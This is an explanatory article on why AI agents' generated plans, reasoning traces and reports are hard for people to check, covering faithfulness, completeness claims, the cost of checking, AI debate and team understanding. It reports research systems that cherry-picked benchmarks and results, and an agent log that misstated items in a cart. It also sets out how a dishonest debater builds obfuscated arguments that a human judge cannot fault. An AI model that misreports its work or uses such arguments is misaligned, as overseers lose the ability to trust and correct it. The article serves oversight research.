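# AI agents' generated plans, reasoning and reports: why people find them hard to check

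## What an AI agent shows people, and which parts can be checked

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use agents to write software, gather information, place orders and draft reports. A long task can involve hundreds of actions, and hardly anyone watches them all, so people judge and steer the work mostly from text the agent generates about it.

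Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, sets entry criteria instead of adding another definition. A product had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into subgoals, change things in its environment rather than only converse, and handle under-specified instructions. In practice, it needed write access to a computer and had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own. The Index also warns that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intentions.

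### From request to answer

An AI agent works in a cycle. A user types a request, and the model receives it with a description of the available tools. The model then writes text, which may include a command, such as one to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to what the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, runs out of time or reaches a point where a person has to step in.

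An AI agent can produce several kinds of text as it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the display of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that operates a browser. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit before anything happens. The plan contains a task breakdown, a division of the job into steps, which is already a claim about what the job consists of. As the agent works, the interface adds a line of text for each action, a short summary for each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. The run ends with a final answer. Some agents also cite sources for their claims, which a reader can in principle check. The model may also write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text it produces while working towards an answer, which the user may or may not be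 able to see.

A useful collective name for the plan, the breakdown, the reasoning and the summaries is intermediate representation: anything an agent produces on the way to a result that stands for the task or its progress. The activity log is the record of the agent's actions, with its own descriptions and summaries, that the interface displays to the user. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this a trace, which invites confusion with the reasoning trace.)

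The log mixes screenshots captured by software with sentences written by the model. The two look alike on the screen, but they may not match. In one session, the agent's task was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and the participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the log's report that the agent had added three items, but the cart in the browser held two.

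### Four levels of access to the reasoning

How much of a model's reasoning a person can inspect depends on what the provider releases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access, which they order by closeness to the model's computation:

1. internal computation: the activations, meaning the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and the causal pathways between them;
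2. the raw reasoning trace: the text the model writes before its answer, unedited;
3. the processed reasoning trace: a summary, or a filtered or compressed version, that the provider releases in place of the raw text;
4. the user-facing explanation: whatever account the interface or the report finally presents.

Information can be lost or added at each step down this list. The step from activations to raw trace raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A plausible trace may omit or misrepresent a factor that decided the answer. When a provider then summarises the raw trace, the summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to gauge confidence. It may also make the reasoning sound more coherent than it was, or introduce claims that the trace doesn't support. The explanation for users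 can depart further from the original reasoning, because clarity, company policy or persuasion may shape it more than fidelity does. Li and colleagues argue that summaries and explanations can change the reasoning in these ways, but they did not measure this, because their experiments cover only activations and raw traces.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the reasoning steps of several models with Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that classifies kinds of thinking, from remembering and applying to evaluating. Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the models' thinking traces but only 5.4% of the steps in the reasoning they wrote out with their final answers, where remembering and applying made up nearly three quarters. The researchers expected a drop of this sort, and it isn't a sign of concealment, since a worked solution normally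 leaves out discarded attempts and corrections. But leaving them out removes the part that is useful to someone looking for the weak step.

Anthropic's Claude models are a commercial example of the processed level. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible thinking text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". As of July 2026, many of the models return no thinking text by default. On an earlier page about its *extended thinking* feature, Anthropic adds that a different model from the one doing the task writes the summary, and that summaries preserve the key ideas while preventing misuse. That may well be right, but a developer who receives only the summary cannot compare it with the raw chain of thought.

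The four levels concern an agent's reasoning, but its actions also leave evidence, such as the address of a page it opened, a file it changed, or a screenshot. A user who can't see the raw trace can still use these records to check many statements about what happened, though they help much less with checking why the agent acted as it did.

### "Generative" and "partially verifiable"

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on how people and agents coordinate, describes agents' output as "generative and only partially verifiable".

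Generative material is text that the model composes anew each time. A bank's website retrieves an account balance from a database, but an agent that writes "your balance is $400" has composed a sentence that may or may not match the database. If asked again, the agent may change the wording, and sometimes the content too. Fluency is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can write an equally smooth sentence with or without a source. Lou and colleagues make this point when they write that coherence can mask weak grounding.

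Material is partially verifiable when a checker can test some of its claims but not others. Which claims in an agent's plan can be tested depends on the checker's expertise, time and access. An accountant can test a tax calculation that a layperson has to take on trust. A reviewer can open twenty cited papers in an afternoon, but only one or two in five minutes. Nobody can compare a summary with a raw trace that the provider withholds.

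Some of what an agent produces can't be checked against a single correct answer. Lou and colleagues note that people in many fields judge work less by whether it is correct than by whether it is appropriate, such as whether it is useful, fits the context or is ethically acceptable. This takes what education researchers call evaluative judgement. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others, and argues that universities should teach it.

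The idea of evaluative judgement is older than the term. *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) draws on Royce Sadler's 1989 description of how an expert assessor combines many partly overlapping criteria into one overall impression, without a formal rule. It also draws on David Boud's 2000 argument that assessment should prepare students to judge their own work throughout their lives. The paper divides the capability into an inner understanding of what good work looks like and the act of judging a particular piece against it. Novices tend to go through a list of criteria, while experts judge the work more as a whole.

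Bearman and colleagues apply this to AI with the example of a birthday sonnet for a colleague. A model can follow the rules of rhyme and metre, but the person who asked for the poem has to decide whether it works for the colleague. A good judgement can be defended by the standards of the field, so it isn't arbitrary. They also warn that people who know little about a subject are the least able to see that a persuasive output is poor.

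### A family at the aquarium

In one seemingly simple task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to work with an AI agent to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and would visit four times in a year. Most participants got the answer wrong.

Children aged three and under enter free, so the two-year-old doesn't need a ticket. If *a* is the price of an adult ticket, *y* the price of a youth ticket and *P* the price of the pass, the pass saves 4(2*a* + *y*) − *P*. The Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page lists a family pass at $249, so the saving in dollars is 8*a* + 4*y* − 249. An agent's answer to the question depends on at least seven different kinds of claim.

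| Claim | What a check takes | Can the user do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Redo the sum | Yes, within a minute |
| A price the agent read from a page | Open the page and find the same ticket for the same date | Usually, unless the price has changed since |
| A price the agent estimated when it found none | Notice that it is an estimate, then find the real price | Yes, after noticing |
| The assumption that the family lives outside Washington State | Compare it with the family's address | Instantly, if the assumption is visible |
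| The claim to have searched enough | Look for options the agent missed | Only in part |
| The account of why the agent chose this route | Compare the account with the model's internal computation | No |
| The claim that the answer suits the family | Weigh it against the family's habits and wishes | Yes, as a judgement |

The arithmetic is the easiest part to check, but people learn the least from checking it, because a sum can be correct even when the numbers in it are wrong. A $5 error in the youth price changes the saving by $20, and the same error in the adult price changes it by $40.

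Reading the price of a pass from a page is equally safe, because the aquarium charges a fixed amount, but ticket prices vary. According to the Seattle Aquarium's *FAQ*, they depend on the expected crowd and on how far ahead one buys, with savings of up to 20% for buying at least two weeks early. The price for a given date never falls but may rise. Because there is no single daily price, a careful answer would add up four different prices or specify the dates. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted an average, another the maximum, and the third weekend prices only. A user who opens the page a day later may also find a different price, and then only a screenshot can show what the agent saw. The agent may also be on the wrong page. One participant noticed that it was not on the aquarium's official website but did nothing about it.

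In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. An estimate is reasonable if it is clearly labeled. But an estimated price can look exactly like a copied one in a finished sum, so the user first has to realize that it needs checking. They can then check it quickly in the ticket calendar.

The family can check an assumption about where they live more easily than an AI monitor (a second system that reads the agent's output to find problems), which reverses the usual order of expertise. The monitor could process the entire log without finding the answer. The aquarium has a separate ticket price for Washington residents, and every adult must show photo ID with a Washington address to get it. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family came from outside Washington when pricing the aquarium, but that they lived in Washington when pricing the Seattle Children's Museum.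 The aquarium's site makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, while the museum's site shows all its prices on one page, so the agent's default seems to have followed the website's layout rather than anything about the family.

The claim to have searched enough is harder to check because it depends on what the agent did not find. For example, an agent could miss a possibly cheaper option on the aquarium's own pages. A pass for two adults costs $149, and every membership lets the holders bring two guests per visit at half price. If the aquarium accepts a member's own child as a guest, which its membership page does not rule out, the family would pay 149 + 2*y* dollars for the year, where *y* is the price of a youth ticket. This is less than the $249 family pass if *y* is below $50.

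Other options depend on who is asking. The Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* page mentions free vouchers for library cardholders and a $50 family membership for Washington residents who receive certain state benefits. Holders of a Microsoft employee card pay $23.50 per adult and $16 per child at the gate. At those prices, four visits would cost the family $252, and the family pass would save them $3. Users may happen to find one of these options and learn that the search missed it, but they can't confirm that a search was complete, however long they look. A participant in a later study by the same team said they could check certain facts but were "sort of trusting" that the search had covered everything.

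An agent's explanation of why it did something is harder to check than what it did. Suppose it writes that it used the official ticket calendar because that was the most reliable source. A user can confirm from the log that the agent opened the calendar. Testing whether reliability had anything to do with that choice takes access to the model's activations and a lot of experimental work. A family planning an outing can't do that, and a longer explanation from the agent wouldn't help, because it would need the same kind of testing.

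The user is best placed to judge whether the answer suits the family, and a stranger could hardly judge it at all. Memberships are non-refundable, and the parents may be hoping for four visits rather than expecting them. If a grandmother often comes along, the aquarium itself recommends a $299 pass that includes one free guest per visit, but an agent answering the literal question has no reason to mention it. These considerations don't make the computed saving wrong, but the parents still have to decide whether it is the number they needed.

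## Theory: why a generated step can be costly to check

In the aquarium task, a user could confirm the $249 price of a family pass by opening one page, but could never fully confirm that the agent had found every discount. More effort would not have removed this difference, because the second claim covers every discount that exists, including any the user has not found.

### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing is missing

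An existence claim states that there is at least one thing of a certain kind, such as a page that lists a price, a paper that supports a sentence, or an input that crashes a program. One example proves it. A completeness claim, such as "I found all the relevant studies", "no cheaper ticket exists" or "nothing in the files contradicts this", states that nothing of a certain kind exists beyond what the agent reported. To confirm it, a checker has to rule out every candidate.

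A completeness claim is much easier to refute than to confirm, because one counterexample is enough. An hour spent looking for gaps without finding any only makes the claim more probable.

Some completeness claims have short proofs because the things they cover share a structure. For example, one line of algebra shows that no even number above 2 is prime. The open web and a folder of contracts have no such structure, so no short proof can show that an agent missed nothing there. A list of the pages the agent opened helps a little, but readers need to know what else was out there to judge whether the list is long enough.

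Many claims of completeness are implicit. A research paper that presents one good result implies that its author didn't get twenty bad ones and discard them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues, who found that two open-source systems for automating research picked favourable benchmarks and selected results after the fact. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss this, and the evaluators needed the logs and code of the whole run to detect it.

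### "Partially verifiable" in economics

Green and Laffont (1986) gave the phrase "partially verifiable" an exact meaning in economics. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* studies a principal who sets the rules and a better-informed party who reports to the principal. (Economists call this party an agent, but they mean a person or a firm.) In the simplest models, the informed party can send any message, true or false. In Green and Laffont's model, the party's true characteristic determines which messages it can send. A job applicant without a degree can't produce a genuine diploma, but an applicant with one can choose not to show it. Each message therefore lets the principal rule out some possibilities but not others.

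Green and Laffont asked when the revelation principle still holds under these conditions. According to this principle, if a set of rules can achieve an outcome, so can a set of rules under which everyone does best by telling the truth. The principle still holds if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C.

Height is an example where the possible lies don't link up. If people can exaggerate their height by up to 5 cm, someone of 170 cm can claim 175 cm and someone of 175 cm can claim 180 cm, but someone of 170 cm can't claim 180 cm. Suppose a club wants to admit people of 175 cm but not people of 170 cm. Asking for 175 cm fails, because people of 170 cm can claim that. Asking for 180 cm works, but only because people of 175 cm exaggerate. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be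 too restrictive, and study schemes that don't depend on truthful reports.

In economics, information is partially verifiable when there are limits on what the sender can say. Applied more loosely to AI output, the term means that a reader can test only some of it. A language model can write "I opened the official ticket calendar" whether or not it did, so its sentences alone are not even partially verifiable in the economists' sense. But if ordinary software takes screenshots automatically and the model can't alter the record, there will be a screenshot of the calendar only if the agent opened it.

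### How much a partial check catches

Suppose an agent's output rests on 40 steps, one of which is wrong. A reader checks 8 of them at random and, if the wrong step is among them, recognises the error 60% of the time. The chance of checking the wrong step is 8/40, or 20%, so the reader has a 12% chance of catching the error (0.20 × 0.60).

What the reader wants to know, though, is how far to trust the outputs that pass. False trust is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reader rejects by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives:

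false trust = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 90% of outputs are right and the reader rejects 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 outputs, the numbers are as follows.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 8 of 40 steps opened (catch rate 12%) | 855 | 88 | 9.3% |
| All 40 steps opened (catch rate 60%) | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |

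A reader who opens a fifth of the steps rejects 57 outputs, 45 of which were right, and the remaining outputs are almost as unreliable as before. Checking lowers false trust only if the reader rejects a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. If *c* equals *f*, false trust stays at exactly *p*, however much time the reader spends checking.

These figures assume that every wrong output contains exactly one wrong step, that the reader does not know where it is, and that all errors are equally easy to recognise. The table also keeps wrongful rejections at 5% even when the reader opens five times as many steps, which is optimistic. If each opened step carries the same risk of a false alarm, a reader who opens all 40 steps rejects about 23% of right outputs, and false trust rises from 4.5% to 5.4%. Measuring real catch rates requires experiments with people.

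### When a check is worth its cost

Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong output and *k* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the reader pays *k* and still suffers the loss when an error slips through, for a total of *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Checking is cheaper when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

that is, when the chance of an error, times the catch rate, times the loss exceeds the cost of checking.

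Suppose a wrong output costs $500, and opening eight steps takes ten minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. The check costs $10 and saves 0.10 × 0.12 × $500 = $6 on average, so it is rational to skip it. Opening all 40 steps would save $30 on average and cost $50, so it isn't worthwhile either. Both checks break even when a wrong output costs about $833, because each additional step adds the same benefit and the same cost. The eight-step check would save an average of 24 cents for the $20 error in the aquarium sum and $600 for a $50,000 contract.

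This simplified rule assumes that repairing a caught error and wrongly rejecting correct work cause no loss. If each means redoing the work at a loss of *R*, the condition becomes *pc*(*L* − *R*) > *k* + (1 − *p*)*fR*, which makes weak checks even less worthwhile. The rule also assumes that the person who decides whether to check bears the loss. An employee who saves ten minutes by forwarding an unchecked report may be acting rationally for themselves but not for the company.

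The reader also has to know *p*, and a weak check is a poor way to learn it. In the example, 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong but the reader catches only 12. If the other 88 errors are never discovered, the reader may conclude that the agent is wrong 1.2% of the time. By that estimate the check saves 72 cents instead of $6, so the reader has even less reason to keep checking.

Knowing which steps to check changes the result much more than diligence does. If experience lets the reader pick eight steps to check, and the wrong step is among them 80% of the time, the catch rate rises to 48% and the same $10 check saves $24.

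### Is checking easier than producing?

People often assume that checking a piece of work takes much less effort than doing it. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, defends a strong version of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was responding to the argument that people couldn't verify important work by advanced AI systems, such as contributions to AI safety research. He called that argument probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appeals to practical experience and offers no detailed argument. Formal results point the same way for particular tasks. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements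 about a computer program is harder than checking proposed ones.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable he means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt, and a task with these properties provides many such scores.

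According to Wei, checking work is not always easier than doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a second, but testing its benefits would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code.

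As evidence for his law, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also observes that a hard-to-score benchmark would struggle to become popular. The results therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how it does on other tasks.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks checking is often hard even for ordinary goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers miss the flaw because they don't know what to look for, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix it. He expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

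Some readers objected that Wentworth had answered a different claim. They said that sitting in a chair and finding it comfortable is easier than building one, even if the chair has hidden faults. Wentworth replied that comfort in the first minute is easy to check, but a sore neck comes later and its cause isn't obvious. He argued that almost anything has some properties that are easy to verify, but these seldom include all the properties that matter.

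The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know whether checking the result is easier than producing it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the result needs to know whether the check is quick and strong enough in absolute terms. A three-hour check of a thirty-hour job takes a tenth of the time, but a reader with fifteen minutes still won't do it.

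Another argument for optimism is that people could use a second AI system to search for faults and check only the ones it finds. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, for example, but once someone has found it, others can usually confirm it quickly. This turns part of a completeness claim (that there are no faults) into a series of existence claims (that a particular fault exists). But if the second system finds nothing, its report is a completeness claim again.

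Christiano's evidence also comes from work among people, and an AI agent lacks some of their reasons to be careful. Mo argues that scientists accept imperfect explanations from colleagues because they can question those colleagues, and because unreliable colleagues lose their reputation. An agent can answer questions, but its answers may not reflect how it reached the result, and it has no career to lose. These differences matter least when people can check a result without knowing how it was produced. In one project on knot theory, neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved the conjectures, so people could trust the theorems without understanding the networks.

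If AI improves fastest where checking is easy, people may come to depend on it for work that it does less well and that they can't easily judge. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite rapid progress on easily verified tasks, and a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading agents. This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of rejections can't show that the gap is growing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) offers some evidence of steady improvement on open-ended tasks. It tested 12 models from a three-year period on one research-reproduction task and found a predictable trend that a simple verdict of useful or useless would have hidden. But this is a single task, and AI could improve steadily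 on open-ended work while that work still falls further behind its performance on verifiable tasks.

Mo describes a different gap, between the amount of scientific output and people's ability to verify it. If agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays constant, the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. This is only a rough illustration, because the doubling times refer to the length of tasks that agents can complete, not the volume of work that needs checking, and better tools could raise the capacity to check.

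### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

A second AI system can help a reader who doesn't know where to look by pointing to the weak step. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges the outcome. The debaters break the dispute into smaller and smaller questions until one is simple enough for the judge to decide.

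*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to one call to a library, then to whether the program uses the version of the library described in the documentation. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

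In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater could often construct one. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

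Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A fast test can show that such a number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and splits the claim in two: there are none below some number *X*, and there are none above it. At least one half must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the judge picks a half, the dishonest debater splits it again. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

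The recipe is fairly general. A debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

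Spot checks don't help the judge much, because every step in an honest argument is right and almost every step in an obfuscated one is too. The debater can also make the argument longer. If there is one wrong step among 4,000 instead of 40, the reader who opens eight catches the error only 0.12% of the time. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, since honest ones may be long too. Experts are often justifiably confident of things that they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable number of steps. An honest debater may therefore have to replace an intuition with an explicit argument that doesn't match how they reached the answer, so such a mismatch isn't proof of dishonesty.

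Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. If the conclusion in the 40-step example fails only when five steps are wrong, a reader who opens eight steps has a 48% chance of recognising at least one of the five, compared with 12% when one wrong step is enough to make it fail.

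An agent's long plan can have the same structure as a dishonest debater's argument, even when the agent doesn't intend to mislead. If forty plausible steps must all hold and one is wrong, they are equally hard to check whether the error was deliberate or came from a misread web page.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw. It has two unequal roles, and a debate proceeds as follows:

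1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims that are supposed to support it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim in the same way, until a human judges the last one directly.

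In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the gain is proportional to the size of the error. Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, whereas doing so won the argument in the older form of debate.

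The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly can win against any estimator if the argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Second, for every prover, including a dishonest one, there is an estimator that uses not too much more computation than the prover and limits the prover's average reward according to how often its answers are right. This part doesn't require the argument to be stable. Together, the two parts imply that a prover trained against an estimator that always responds well does best by answering almost all questions correctly.

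As an example of stability, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. A chain of 40 steps that must all hold has *ρ* = 40, because small chances of error in each step can add up to a chance 40 times as large for the whole chain. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. For a chain in which every step must hold, this is about as many debates as there are steps, so the method saves no work over checking every step.

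When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them all, even the correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't separate correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones.

The theorem also holds only on average over a set of questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. It takes the human's final judgement as the standard of truth, so a judge who makes systematic mistakes would reward wrong answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can run its procedure for finding one in practice, because each step requires access to the correct answers. Developers would have to train an estimator and hope that it comes close. The first version of the paper also contained an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as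 authors found and corrected it.

For software, the approach means asking for evidence that doesn't depend on any one item. A reviewer who can't find a bug can still estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests there, and enough tests can support the code even if no single test is convincing. Mathematical proofs are harder, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

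## Theory: what partly checkable work does to a team's shared understanding

On a long project, people see an agent's work a few steps at a time, over days or weeks, and talk to the agent in between. This should make errors easier to find, because every exchange is a chance to notice a misunderstanding. Theories of teamwork, which researchers developed largely by studying flight crews and military units, assume that it does.

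### Situation awareness and shared mental models

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A failure at the first level can undermine the other two. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing gear light. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged, so they didn't realise where the aircraft was heading, and it crashed into the Florida Everglades.

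Members of a team also need shared situation awareness, meaning a compatible understanding of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. They don't all need to know the same things. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a navigator. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but should know when the navigator's radar scope is missing crucial flight information, and supply it.

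The pilot can do this unprompted because the two have a shared mental model, which is lasting knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's roles. Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now, as when a cook whose mental model covers how the kitchen runs also knows that the soup is about to boil over.

The early evidence for shared mental models was mostly indirect. In a 1952 study that Stout and colleagues describe, members of B-29 bomber crews took a test on the duties of seven crewmates. Crews whose members scored higher also received better performance ratings. This fits the theory, but good crews may simply learn more about one another.

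Lou and colleagues point out that this theory assumes repeated interaction brings team members' understanding closer together, which they call its stabilising logic. On this account, members compare what they expected with what happened, discover where they differ, and correct their models. This requires the task, the goals and the teammates' behaviour to stay stable enough for the corrections to accumulate.

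The assumption can fail even among people. Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001), in *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, expected team members' mental models to converge, but the models "did not become more similar over time". As roles became more specialised, people interacted less and shared less of their understanding. More interaction might have helped those teams, but Lou and colleagues claim that with agents, interaction itself can make understanding diverge.

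### How interaction can make a misunderstanding worse

Lou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about an agent:

- **What it will do.** The agent chooses its steps as it goes and may change course halfway through.
- **The standing of what it produces.** A plan, summary or explanation may or may not have a sound basis, and the reader often can't tell.
- **What governs it.** A model update, new instructions from the provider, additional tools or stored memories can make the "same" agent behave differently from one session to the next.

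The second kind is the most relevant to generated text. Lou and colleagues argue that people treat fluent, coherent writing as a sign of competence, so they trust it early and may lose that trust suddenly when an error comes to light. Endsley (*Ironies of artificial intelligence*, 2023) adds that conversational answers hide the cues people normally use to judge information, such as its source, its age and any conflicting data. She was writing about 2023 chatbots, but agents that cite their sources restore some of these cues for readers who open the sources.

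A plausible early step then becomes an anchor: people judge later work against it and look less hard for alternatives. The agent also builds on that step, so changing it means redoing everything that followed. The agent may also revise its understanding of the task faster than a person can follow, so the person may comment on a version the agent has already replaced.

Human feedback should correct these errors, but earlier AI output shapes that feedback. Suppose an agent offers two ways to organise a report and the user picks one. The agent may treat the choice as evidence of what the user wanted, although the user might have preferred an option the agent didn't offer. Lou and colleagues call this feedback endogeneity.

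The result can be "representational drift", in which the agent's version of the task moves away from what people intended, although each step remains "locally coherent and incrementally defensible". No single step is bad enough for anyone to object. Quick agreement may therefore be a poor sign, because it can mean the person and the agent settled on the same early mistake.

### A job-training course

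Suppose a charity wants to know whether its job-training course helps people find work. A lottery gave 500 applicants a place and left another 500 on the waiting list, and the charity knows who had a job a year later. An agent analyses the data, and the course manager oversees the agent.

The agent's plan starts with a routine line about removing incomplete records, and the manager approves it. But the incomplete records belong to the 200 people who left the course early and never filled in the exit form.

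| Group | People | In work after a year | Share in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Enrolled, complete record | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Enrolled, incomplete record | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone who enrolled | 500 | 240 | 48% |

The agent reports that 60% of the course group found work, compared with 50% of the waiting list. The manager is pleased and asks what each additional job costs. Each place costs $2,000 and the gain is 10 percentage points, so the agent calculates $20,000. The manager then asks which parts of the course to expand, and the agent compares what graduates wrote on their exit forms. In its report three weeks later, the agent recommends doubling the size of the course.

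The arithmetic is correct and each step follows from the one before. But only 48% of all the people who enrolled found work, slightly fewer than on the waiting list, so the data contain no evidence that the course helped. The charity had asked whether offering the course helps people, but the agent ended up comparing people who finished the course with everyone on the waiting list, and those who finish a course may be more likely to find work anyway. The manager's feedback didn't correct this, because the manager took the 60% for granted in every request.

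An update to the agent could add to the confusion. If it led the agent to include incomplete records the following year, the same results would appear as 48% instead of 60%, and the manager might conclude that the course had got worse.

The manager could have found the problem in a minute by comparing the 300 people in the analysis with the 500 who enrolled, but nothing in the report gave them a reason to check.

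### Knowing the state of the work without overseeing it

At any point in those three weeks, the manager could have accurately said what the agent had finished, what it had found and what it would do next, so their situation awareness was good by the usual tests. But they didn't know which rule had produced the main result.

Lou and colleagues call this condition oversight decoupling, in which people know the state of a task but do not effectively oversee how the agent decides. They can see outcomes but not the policy behind them, and coherent outcomes make them feel in control. The manager could have stopped the project at any time but saw no reason to.

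Asking the manager whether they felt informed wouldn't have revealed the problem. Endsley cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. She suggests several reasons, including that people get limited feedback and don't know what information they're missing.

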